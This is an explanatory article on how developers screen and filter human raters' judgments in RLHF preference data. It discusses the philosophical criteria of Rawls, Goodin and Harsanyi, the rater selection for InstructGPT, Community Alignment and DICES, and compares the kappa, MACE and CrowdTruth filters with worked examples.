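# Filtering biased or uninformed judgments in AI preference data and deliberation tools

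## What counts as a distorted judgment, and how a filter can go wrong

Developers of AI chatbots train and test their models partly on human judgments. In the simplest case, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of these choices. The people who choose are called raters (or annotators or labelers), and the record of their choices is called preference data. Some raters hurry, some do not know the subject, and some judge by their own interests or prejudices. Public consultations about how AI systems should behave have the same problems. Developers and researchers have responded with filters, which are steps that remove, give less weight to, or change judgments that someone thinks are distorted. A filter may screen people beforehand, discard judgments afterwards, or give people information and a chance to talk before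 they decide.

### From a judgment to a training target

Developers usually train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, the developer collects preference data and uses it to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward responses that score well.

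Raters can score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare responses. Training mostly uses comparisons. Some interfaces also ask how strongly a rater prefers one response. Lambert describes an early project that used an eight-point scale for this, but its developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.

The reward model gives each response a number, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a rater's preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

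P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If many raters judge one pair and a share p of them prefers A, the best-fitting gap between A's score and B's is ln(p / (1 − p)). With six raters out of ten for A, the gap is ln 1.5, or about +0.41. The formula counts every click equally, whatever the reason for it, so if two of those six click on B by mistake, only four are left for A, the gap becomes −0.41, and the last step of RLHF trains the chatbot toward B.

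Written principles can also serve as the target. In Constitutional AI, a model compares responses using a list of rules, and its verdicts replace those of raters.

Filtering addresses only one of several weaknesses in preference data. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on preferences alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model, even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons.

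### Four sources of distortion

A judgment is distorted when inattention, ignorance, self-interest or prejudice shapes it in a way the person would not defend on reflection. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) disputes the assumption that the preferences people express reflect what they intend, and identifies time pressure as one condition under which they do not.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a city would gain and lose by replacing parking on a shopping street with a bike lane. Response A is short and accurate, and quotes a spokesman for the city's delivery riders, many of whom are immigrants. A rater chooses Response B, which is twice as long, opposes the lane and gives a false accident figure.

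She may have been inattentive, skimming both texts at the end of her shift and choosing the longer one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how raters who are tired, who do not care, or who find the content hard to evaluate may assume that longer is better, which leads the reward model to exaggerate the value of length. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, draw parallels with survey research, where some respondents settle for the first acceptable option and others pick the same position on the screen for every question. The design of the task is partly responsible. In one experiment they report, labelers marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Labelers who saw the two questions on separate screens applied both labels more often than those who saw them on one screen, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better.

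Or she may have been ignorant. She reads both responses carefully, has no way of knowing that the accident figure is false, and finds B better supported. Raters can also misunderstand the question or some of its terms. Giving them a "don't know" option may not help much. In another experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, fewer than three percent of the labelers who had that option chose it.

She would make the same choice out of self-interest if she owned a shop on such a street and feared losing customers who come by car. Eckman and colleagues describe someone with the opposite interest, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes. He is more likely than other people to volunteer to label pictures of possible violations, and to see violations in them. A rater can also have an interest in the task rather than the topic. For example, survey respondents learn to answer "no" when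 a "yes" brings follow-up questions.

Finally, she may distrust immigrants and mark A down for quoting their spokesman. Eckman and colleagues review research that has found signs of this kind of influence among labelers. Conservative labelers, for example, are less likely than others to flag anti-Black language. But we can't tell from a correlation across a group whether a given labeler let a text pass out of prejudice or because he sincerely draws the boundary of offensive language somewhere else.

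Another rater might look up the accident figure, find that it is false, and still prefer B because only B considers disabled people who need to park near the shops. Her judgment is sincere and informed, but the dataset records the same preference for B over A as it does for the other four. A filter therefore needs information besides the choice, such as how long a rater took, her answers to test questions, other raters' choices, or what she says after learning more. All of these are ambiguous. In one study, labelers flagged fewer tweets as they went on, and the experiment could not establish whether they had grown tired or had changed their standard after seeing worse tweets. Some raters also have no settled opinion to distort until someone asks them for one.

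### Grounds for discounting a judgment

John Rawls's 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* is a classic statement of the idea that a judgment's weight depends on how the person reached it. Rawls wanted a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He proposed collecting the considered judgments of competent judges and then looking for principles that would yield the same verdicts case by case.

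Rawls defines a competent judge as someone of at least normal intelligence who knows the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which includes having an open mind and making a conscientious effort to allow for their own prejudices, and must have a sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from experience or imagination. Such a person's judgment counts as considered if they have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome, have inquired into the facts and heard all sides, and feel certain of the verdict. They must also reach it without consciously applying ethical principles. The case must be a real conflict of interests of a familiar kind, and competent judges at other times and places must decide similar cases the same way.

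Paid rating falls well short of the conditions for good judgment. Many prompts are hypothetical to the rater. A rater who expects to lose work over unusual answers has reason to fear giving them, so a filter that punishes outliers can itself undermine those conditions. Clients also give raters detailed instructions on priorities and corner cases, and Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow these instructions or their own values.

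Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from preferences so perverse that they seem to deserve no respect, such as a sadist's. He contrasts two ways of handling them. An output filter forbids certain results whatever people want, as legal rights usually do, or as a rule barring a chatbot from one kind of answer would. An input filter refuses to count certain preferences at all, as when a rater's click is dropped from the data. Goodin defends input filters mainly on grounds that the person herself supplies. If she chose without full information, her choice may not reflect what she wants. She may also wish to be rid of one of her own preferences, in which case ignoring it respects her. He observes that people already filter some of their own preferences in collective decisions, where they tend to give their public-spirited reasons and hold back the private ones, though he concedes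 that malevolence on principle would still get through.

The economist John Harsanyi addressed that remainder. He defined the good of a society as the average of its members' utilities, then asked which preferences should count. He replaced the preferences a person's behaviour shows with her true preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice. This corrects for inattention and ignorance. He also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where they are somebody's true preferences. He argued that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

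The extra exclusion matters for prejudice. A committed bigot may defend his judgment after any amount of reflection, and then the judgment is not distorted by the test of reflection alone. Anyone who wants to discount it needs a moral reason like Harsanyi's, because they can't claim to be only correcting a mistake.

A standing objection to such conditions is that whoever sets them decides whose judgment counts, and may choose ones that exclude people who would give unwelcome answers. Rawls's reply was to define competent judges by their traits, not by their verdicts in particular cases or the principles they hold. He wanted to use their verdicts as evidence for moral principles, which would have been circular if he had picked the judges for accepting those principles. The traits also had to be ones that help people come to know things. He thought that reserving competence for a race, a class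 or an institution was a mark of ideology.

His reply suggests checking whether a filter would still have discarded a rater if she had chosen A instead of B and everything else about her had stayed the same. A limit on response time passes this check. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice fails because it depends on what the person wants, and he admitted that there was still no satisfactory theory of legitimate interests. Rawls's own list partly fails too. If a third of the competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot say, he drops all their judgments as unstable, so whether one judge counts depends on what the others chose. In preference data, the same rule would remove the contested questions first. That helps only if disagreement between raters is noise, and Lambert leaves open whether it is noise or signal.

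A condition can pass the check because its wording ignores verdicts, yet still track them in effect. If scores on a reasoning test correlate with schooling, and schooling correlates with opinions about bike lanes, the test will shift the verdict even though nobody looked at anyone's answers. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends screening raters for competence before they start and treats the ability to reason well as a basic requirement, but it also warns against fitting models to the dominant worldview of a narrow group of annotators. A demanding entrance test could worsen that problem. Rawls deliberately kept the bar low because he assumed that ordinary people have moral insight too, not only brilliant ones.

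### Wrongful removal and missed distortion

A filter can fail in two ways. It can discard a sincere and informed judgment (a wrongful removal), or it can let a distorted judgment through (a missed distortion). Tightening a filter usually reduces missed distortions but adds wrongful removals.

An invented example with the two bike-lane responses shows how the trade-off can turn out. A developer has 1,000 judgments, of which 800 are sincere and informed and 200 are random clicks split evenly between A and B. Traffic engineers made 100 of the 800 informed judgments. They recognise the false figure in B at once, answer quickly and all choose A. The other 700 raters take time to look the figure up; 330 choose A, and 370 choose B because they think its fuller treatment outweighs the error. The developer considers discarding every judgment that took less than 10 seconds, or every judgment that took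 less than 30.

| | No filter | 10-second limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals (of 800) | 0 | 16 | 160 |
| Missed distortions (of 200) | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Distorted share of what remains | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Share choosing response A | 53% | 53% | 49% |

The 30-second limit gives the cleanest data by the usual measure, since it more than halves the share of distorted judgments, but it also reverses the majority. It wrongly removes 160 people, 80 of them engineers, and without those engineers B has the majority. The random clicks had done little harm because they cancelled out.

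Distortions that lean one way do more damage. Suppose all 200 inattentive raters choose B because it is longer. A then gets 43 percent with no filter, 46 percent with the 10-second limit and 45 percent with the stricter 30-second limit, compared with 54 percent among the sincere and informed judgments. The 10-second limit does slightly better than the 30-second one, but neither gives A a majority.

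A single accuracy figure for a filter would hide most of this, so it helps to put four questions to each one.

A filter can miss distortions it wasn't designed to catch. For example, a minimum response time is meant to screen out inattentive answers, but a shopkeeper who answers slowly and carefully to protect her business will pass it.

A time limit measures only how long a rater takes. Studies often also report how frequently the remaining raters agree, but agreement rises when a filter removes dissenters of any kind, whether careless or expert.

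Whose judgments a filter removes or changes matters more than how many, as the example of the engineers shows. If a filter works by informing people or letting them argue, it excludes nobody, so a reviewer can check which way the answers moved and whether the new information explains the movement.

Researchers can seldom tell which distorted judgments a filter missed, because they would need an independent way to distinguish distorted judgments from sound ones, and if a reliable one were easy to apply, they would already be using it as the filter. They can check factual judgments against a reference answer, but for value judgments they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether people stand by a judgment once they know more.

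## Selecting raters before they start: InstructGPT and Community Alignment

A developer can filter judgments before collecting them by testing raters before hiring them, but someone has to decide what counts as passing. OpenAI's researchers used their own judgments as the standard when they recruited raters for InstructGPT, a family of language models trained with RLHF to follow users' instructions. In 2025, Meta checked whether raters for Community Alignment, a public preference dataset, were paying attention and could explain their choices, but it did not grade the choices themselves.

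### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. In earlier projects raters had mostly compared summaries. The prompts for InstructGPT covered far more kinds of task, and some touched on controversial topics. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful responses. Candidates went through four checks:

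- They flagged sensitive speech in a set of prompts and responses. "Sensitive" covered anything that could cause strong negative feelings, for instance because it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had flagged the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- They ranked several model responses to users' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
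- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
- They answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble a team that could jointly recognise sensitive speech about many groups.

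The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the flagging and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The fourth check had no objective score, so they made the final selection subjectively, using anonymised records.

The test is meant mainly to screen out candidates who don't know what would hurt or offend other people. Raw agreement doesn't correct for chance, so if three quarters of the flagging items were harmless, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75 percent, though the ranking and writing checks would probably catch them. The self-assessment is easy to inflate, and people who want the job have a reason to do so. The description of the screening also omits how many people applied or failed, so outsiders can't estimate how many were wrongly removed.

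### The raters who skipped the test

OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors but did not test these raters first. They produced no training data, because the researchers wanted to know whether the models would also suit people whose preferences had not shaped them.

Screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), while held-out raters agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from, about equally often. One could conclude that the screening test didn't help, or even did harm.

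The numbers don't support that conclusion, because OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random. The groups may have differed in experience or background as well as in screening.

They may also have judged different material. The training raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, most of them from closely related versions of one model. The held-out raters compared finished models with much weaker ones, which is probably easier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient raters on the easiest. A gap of 4.7 points could easily come from a different mix of items. The instructions also changed, putting helpfulness first for training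 data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations.

Overall agreement would also barely show whether screening improved judgments of sensitive content, because only 6.9 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained any. If screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 points and changed nothing else, overall agreement would have risen by 1.4 points. Agreement may be the wrong measure anyway. A team that OpenAI picked to cover many cultural groups might disagree more often because its members notice different things.

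For the same reason, the similar preferences between models are weak evidence. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of direct comparisons. With a difference that large, two groups could disagree sharply about sensitive responses and still rank the models in the same order.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how far preferences carry over between people. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by the group they had not seen, and 72.4 percent of those made by the raters they were trained on. But these groups apparently all came from the screened team, so the result doesn't show what screening changed. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have had to hire some candidates regardless of their scores and give everyone the same items,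 including many sensitive ones.

### Leaving out raters who disagree with researchers

OpenAI tested whether raters agreed with its researchers because an earlier summarization project had produced a model whose summaries the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes telling them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement, and later fired the lowest performers.

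They measured agreement by counting how often a rater and a researcher preferred the same summary, leaving out cases where either was indifferent. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time across the training data. On a subset that several researchers had labeled, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The researchers' labels were therefore a quite noisy standard, and a rater who matched one researcher would often have contradicted another. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 percent.

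The team then tried filtering the data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Raters' low-confidence judgments were less useful than their confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out workers who agreed less with researchers "did not help" either, though the paper gives no figures for this.

One likely explanation is that a rater who matches the researchers 65 percent of the time still supplies 65 useful choices for every 35 misleading ones. As long as the errors are scattered, each extra judgment adds something, and removing the rater costs data. (Taking the majority choice of three raters did bring the labels closer to the researchers' own.)

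However, the finding comes from raters who had already passed a threshold, and the worst of them had gone, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer hired everyone who applied. Reward-model accuracy also measures only how well the model predicts human choices. If most raters shared a distortion, a reward model that learned it would look accurate.

### Agreement and prejudice

People's politics affect what they find offensive, though they seldom affect how people judge a summary of a Reddit post. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States each rate the same 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts expressed anti-Black views. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including a racist-beliefs scale that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial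 minorities.

The table gives the correlations between those attitudes and the ratings of the anti-Black posts. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the attitude tended to rate the posts as less offensive or less racist.

| Attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
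| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | +0.38 | +0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | +0.53 |

These associations are strong for this kind of research. A correlation of −0.57 means that differences in racist beliefs are associated with roughly a third of the variation in how racist people thought the posts were. A second study, which more closely resembled ordinary data collection, also found the association with racist beliefs. It used 571 posts and 173 raters, with six ratings per post.

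If OpenAI's researchers regarded posts like these as sensitive, a candidate with strong racist beliefs would disagree with the researchers more often and be more likely to fail. A test of agreement therefore probably keeps out some prejudice, but how much depends on the items. A cutoff of 75 percent on a 100-item test allows 25 disagreements. If ten items concern Black people, a candidate can disagree with the researchers on all ten and still pass.

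The same test would count against people with different reasons for giving the posts lower ratings, such as supporters of unrestricted speech. OpenAI's wording helps these candidates to some extent. It asked about anything that *could* cause strong negative feelings, whereas Sap and colleagues asked for people's own perceptions, so a candidate could predict the offence correctly while thinking the offended reader mistaken. But the wording also helps prejudiced candidates, who can pass the test if they know what the researchers will flag, and then give offence to minorities no weight when ranking responses.

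The test also can't detect a prejudice that the researchers share. In the same research, conservative raters and those with high racist-beliefs scores were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If a research team misread harmless posts in this dialect as toxic, candidates who speak it and left the posts unflagged would score lower than candidates who made the team's mistake. A test of agreement is circular in the way Rawls wanted to avoid, because it picks judges mostly by their verdicts.

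We don't know which way OpenAI's screening shifted the political or moral views of its team of raters. Nineteen raters answered a demographic survey, but it did not cover political views. Most respondents were under 35, nearly 90 percent had a university degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the models with the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the raters and the researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

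### Checking attention and reasons

Meta built Community Alignment to record disagreement, so testing raters for agreement with its staff would have defeated the purpose. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The instructions, reproduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), told raters to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what they thought the company might value.

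The main worry was that raters would rush. Every rater first completed ten training tasks, each a multi-turn conversation. Across the training phase, 9.4 percent of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the prompt requested an essay for a school science project, one response was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. It also organised raters into groups of 500 from the same country and language, and did not let a group proceed until it had passed at least 85 percent of its attention tests.

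The attention tests alone were a fairly weak filter on individual raters. On those figures, a rater who did only the ten required tasks would have seen about one test on average, and the two-failure rule could apply only to people who saw more than one. Someone clicking at random would also choose the relevant response one time in four.

Meta also screened raters by their written reasons. During training, raters had to justify their choice at every turn, and auditors graded a sample of the justifications as high, medium or low quality. In the main phase, raters had to justify 28 percent of their annotations. Meta removed people who repeatedly wrote poor justifications, pasted in text, or seemed to be using AI tools to write them. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks, equivalent to about a tenth of the number of people in the dataset.

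Someone who chose the longer bike-lane answer without reading it will struggle to justify the choice. But a rater who believed the false accident figure can write an excellent explanation that cites it, and the shopkeeper who wants to keep her parking spaces can also explain her choice well. Auditors who grade explanations on detail will pass both. Attention checks don't screen out prejudice either. Sap and colleagues used three in their larger study and still found the correlations in the table.

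Sincere people could fail Meta's checks because of language. Raters judged responses in French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi or English, but they had to justify their choices in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them. The vendor also screened raters for some proficiency in English before they started. An Italian with clear preferences but weak English might have been screened out, or might have written explanations that looked careless. If she used a translation tool, an auditor might have suspected that an AI wrote them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

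The practical demands of the work also excluded some people. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call, and education was the hardest characteristic to balance. Meta ran a second round of collection aimed at groups the first had missed, and published balanced subsets covering 2,215 people. This corrects for some of the people who never took part, but only on age, gender and ethnicity. The account of the quality checks doesn't compare the removed raters' choices with everyone else's, so we can't tell whether removing them changed the results.

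### What developers have disclosed since

Outsiders know about InstructGPT's raters because OpenAI published the details. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies for information including how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. He found nothing more on this from OpenAI after the InstructGPT paper, though he checked documents up to GPT-5.

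Anthropic's main account of how it selected raters also dates from 2022. The company recruited mostly US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, picked the most prolific, and reported that it did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. It largely let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state only that it works with data platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers.

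In 2023, Meta described a multi-step assessment for Llama 2 that tested reading, writing, sensitive topics and agreement with Meta's quality criteria. Chalkidis notes that these tests were for people who wrote example answers, and that Meta did not make clear whether raters of preference data took them too. Later Llama documents add nothing on selection. Google mentions considering diversity in certain data projects for Gemini but does not describe how it screens raters. Chalkidis found no information for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

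His survey covers models released up to August 2025, so developers may have published more since. The 2026 paper on Community Alignment is much more detailed than any of the later documents he reviewed. But it describes a research dataset, so it doesn't show how Meta selects raters for its own chatbots. Human raters may also matter less than they did in 2022, since Meta reported that most of the data it used in the later stages of training Llama 3 came from models.

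## Removing raters afterwards: the DICES safety dataset

A developer who has already collected judgments can search them for signs of carelessness and drop the raters responsible. Outsiders can rarely check such a filter because the removed judgments are usually discarded. Google researchers kept them in DICES, a public dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, and recorded which raters they had rejected. Other researchers have since used the dataset to test whether statistical filters identify the same raters.

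### How Google chose 19 raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to record how people from different backgrounds disagree about safety. One part of their data, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged all 350, answering 16 questions per conversation about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict for a conversation "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was "unsure", and otherwise it was "safe".

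The median time per conversation was two minutes, which adds up to nearly 12 hours of work for each rater, so people had a reason to hurry. After everyone had finished, the researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work. They looked for people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. To measure speed, they calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time (60, 40 or 30 seconds). They then picked the outliers by hand, using these figures and other behaviour.

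The rule against identical labels is easy to justify here. Google's in-house experts rated more than 40 percent of the conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme, so a rater who rated all 350 the same probably wasn't reading them. Speed is a more ambiguous sign of carelessness, because some people, like the traffic engineers in the bike-lane example, judge quickly and well.

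Neither rule refers to a rater's background, but the removals fell unevenly. Judging by the rater counts before and after, Google removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. It removed none of the 22 Latine raters, though an even spread would have removed about three. If Google had picked 19 people at random, it would have removed 14 or more men only about one time in 50. The removals may still have been justified, because the men may have rushed more often, but they changed whose opinions the dataset contains. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed the DICES ratings and found strong effects of race and gender in combination, so removing more men than women could shift the average verdict even if every removed rater had been careless.

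The remaining 104 raters called just over 60 percent of the conversations safe and 33 percent unsafe, and were unsure about 6 percent. Their majority verdict differed from the experts' in 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in only 4 percent was it the reverse. The experts write Google's rating guidelines, so they may have noticed harms that other people missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy. Either way, a rater who always agreed with the experts would have matched the majority on only 66 percent of conversations, and a filter based on agreement with the majority might have removed her. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from rater error and badly designed tasks.

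### Scoring raters by their answers

Many datasets don't include how long raters took to answer. A developer then has only the answers, and the obvious filter is to drop raters who often disagree with everyone else.

Suppose most raters call 70 of 100 conversations safe and 30 unsafe. One rater reads nothing and always clicks "safe", so he agrees with the majority on 70. Another reads everything and answers sincerely, but has a stricter standard than most. She calls 35 of the 70 "safe" conversations unsafe and otherwise matches the majority, so she agrees with it on 65. If the developer requires 68 percent agreement, the filter keeps the first rater and removes the second.

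**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from how often each person uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The clicker says "safe" every time and the majority says it 70 percent of the time, so p_e is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. His kappa is 0 because this equals his observed agreement. For the sincere rater, who says "safe" 35 times and "unsafe" 65 times, p_e is 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.44. Her kappa is (0.65 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.375, which ranks her above the clicker even though his observed agreement is higher. To filter a whole group, researchers usually calculate kappa for every pair of raters and average each person's scores.

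**MACE**, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, tries to infer the right answers and the reliability of the raters at the same time. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, start from a simple story about how the labels arise:

- Each item i has one true label, T_i. Before anyone answers, every label is equally likely to be the true one.
- Each rater j has a competence θ_j, which is the probability that they make an honest attempt at any given item. With probability 1 − θ_j they are "spamming" on it instead. The variable S_ij is 1 if they are spamming and 0 if they are not.
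- If S_ij = 0, the rater's answer A_ij is the true label.
- If S_ij = 1, the rater draws the answer from a personal set of probabilities, ξ_j, which is the same for every item. A person who always clicks "safe" when spamming has ξ_j(safe) = 1.

The researcher sees only the answers. The true labels and the spamming variables are hidden, so the probability of the recorded answers is a sum over all their possible values:

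P(A; θ, ξ) = Σ_T,S ∏_i [ P(T_i) ∏_j P(S_ij; θ_j) P(A_ij | S_ij, T_i; ξ_j) ]

Fitting the model means finding the θ and ξ that maximize this probability. In the basic version, the algorithm starts from random values and estimates how likely each label is to be true. It then re-estimates each rater's competence from those estimates, and repeats both steps 50 times. The researcher runs this procedure from 100 random starting points and keeps the best result. A second version adds the prior assumption that most raters either try or don't care, with few in between.

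For one rater and one item, adding up the two cases gives

P(A_ij = a | T_i = t) = θ_j · [a = t] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a)

where [a = t] is 1 if the answer is the true label and 0 if it isn't. This is enough to score the two raters in the example, if the majority's labels stand in for the truth. The clicker said "safe" on all 30 unsafe items, which he would never do while trying, so his best-fitting competence is 0. The sincere rater caught all 30 unsafe items but called half of the safe ones unsafe. The best fit for her is θ = 0.5 and ξ(unsafe) = 1, which describes someone who tries half the time and otherwise clicks "unsafe".

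So MACE also ranks her above the clicker, but it misdescribes her. The model assumes that anyone who tries gets the right answer, so it can't represent a careful person with a different standard. Hovy and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model simple, and they admit that it isn't realistic.

They also built MACE to weight raters rather than discard them, although other researchers have since used θ to exclude people. MACE would keep the sincere rater in the data but still discount most heavily the judgments on which she differs from other people. With the values above, her "unsafe" only doubles the odds that a conversation is unsafe, while the same answer from someone with a competence of 0.8, whose spam clicks are evenly split, multiplies the odds by nine.

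**CrowdTruth** takes account of the fact that some items are harder than others. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) sets out the idea that careless raters shouldn't make an item look ambiguous, and that an ambiguous item shouldn't make its raters look careless. Its worker quality score multiplies two measures. The first is how closely a rater's answers match those of each other rater, and the second is how closely they match everyone else's answers added together. Leaving out the terms that put the scores on a common scale, they are

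WWA(i) = Σ_j,u sim(i, j, u) · WQS(j) · UQS(u)

WUA(i) = Σ_u sim(i, u) · UQS(u)

WQS(i) = WWA(i) · WUA(i)

Here i and j are raters and u is an item. UQS(u) is high when raters agree about the item, and "sim" is the similarity between two sets of answers. The scores depend on one another, so the software recalculates them until they stop changing. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 workers, 19 of whom choose label A. The worker who chooses B receives a heavy penalty, which would be much lighter if the workers were evenly split.

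The sincere rater's score therefore depends on how many people share her doubts. Suppose 35 of the conversations the majority calls safe are contested, with 60 percent of raters saying "safe" and 40 percent "unsafe". On the other 65, 90 percent of raters agree with the majority. The table shows how each method scores her and the clicker. For simplicity, the CrowdTruth figures weight all other raters equally.

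| Score | Always clicks "safe" | Sincere rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 70% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |
| MACE competence | 0 | 0.5 |
| CrowdTruth, if she dissents on the contested items | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| CrowdTruth, if she dissents on the clear items | 0.36 | 0.30 |

CrowdTruth ranks her far above the clicker if four in ten people share her doubts, but below him if only one in ten does. It therefore protects a large minority but not a lone dissenter, who might be the only person to recognise a slur.

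Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, for which experts had supplied the right answers. The version with the prior assumption produced competence scores that correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with how often raters were right. Kappa did worse on all three tasks. On one, its correlation was only 0.13, because nearly everybody correctly chose the same few labels and kappa counted much of their agreement as chance. Hovy and colleagues also point out that filtering by agreement has no natural stopping point, because each removal of the biggest outlier raises overall agreement, even if this continues until only one rater is left.

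Those tasks had right answers, however. Whether a chatbot's joke about religion is safe may not have one.

### Testing the filters on real raters

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested all three methods on subjective judgments. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of people whom the original researchers had identified as spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were usable. One was DICES-350, where the 19 rejected raters make up 15 percent of the total. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. It asked 16 questions about their experiences, and the original researchers had marked 40 of the workers (19 percent) as spammers.

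Each method ranked the raters by reliability. Fleisig and colleagues then removed raters one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and compared the removals with the spam labels. They measured accuracy, the share of all raters whom a method classified correctly.

By this measure, a filter that removes nobody is 85 percent accurate on DICES and 81 percent accurate on the survey, because most raters aren't spammers. Removing a flagged rater adds one correct classification and removing anyone else subtracts one, so a method beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes were flagged.

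On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method did better than removing no one, because at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were classed as genuine in the survey's own analysis. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better than removing no one as long as they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters, while CrowdTruth soon did worse. The best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent.

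Four percent of the DICES raters is only about five people. Even if all five were among the 19 whom Google rejected, the filter would miss the other 14. A developer who removed 15 percent, to match the true number of spammers, would catch more of them but would also discard more people who had done nothing wrong.

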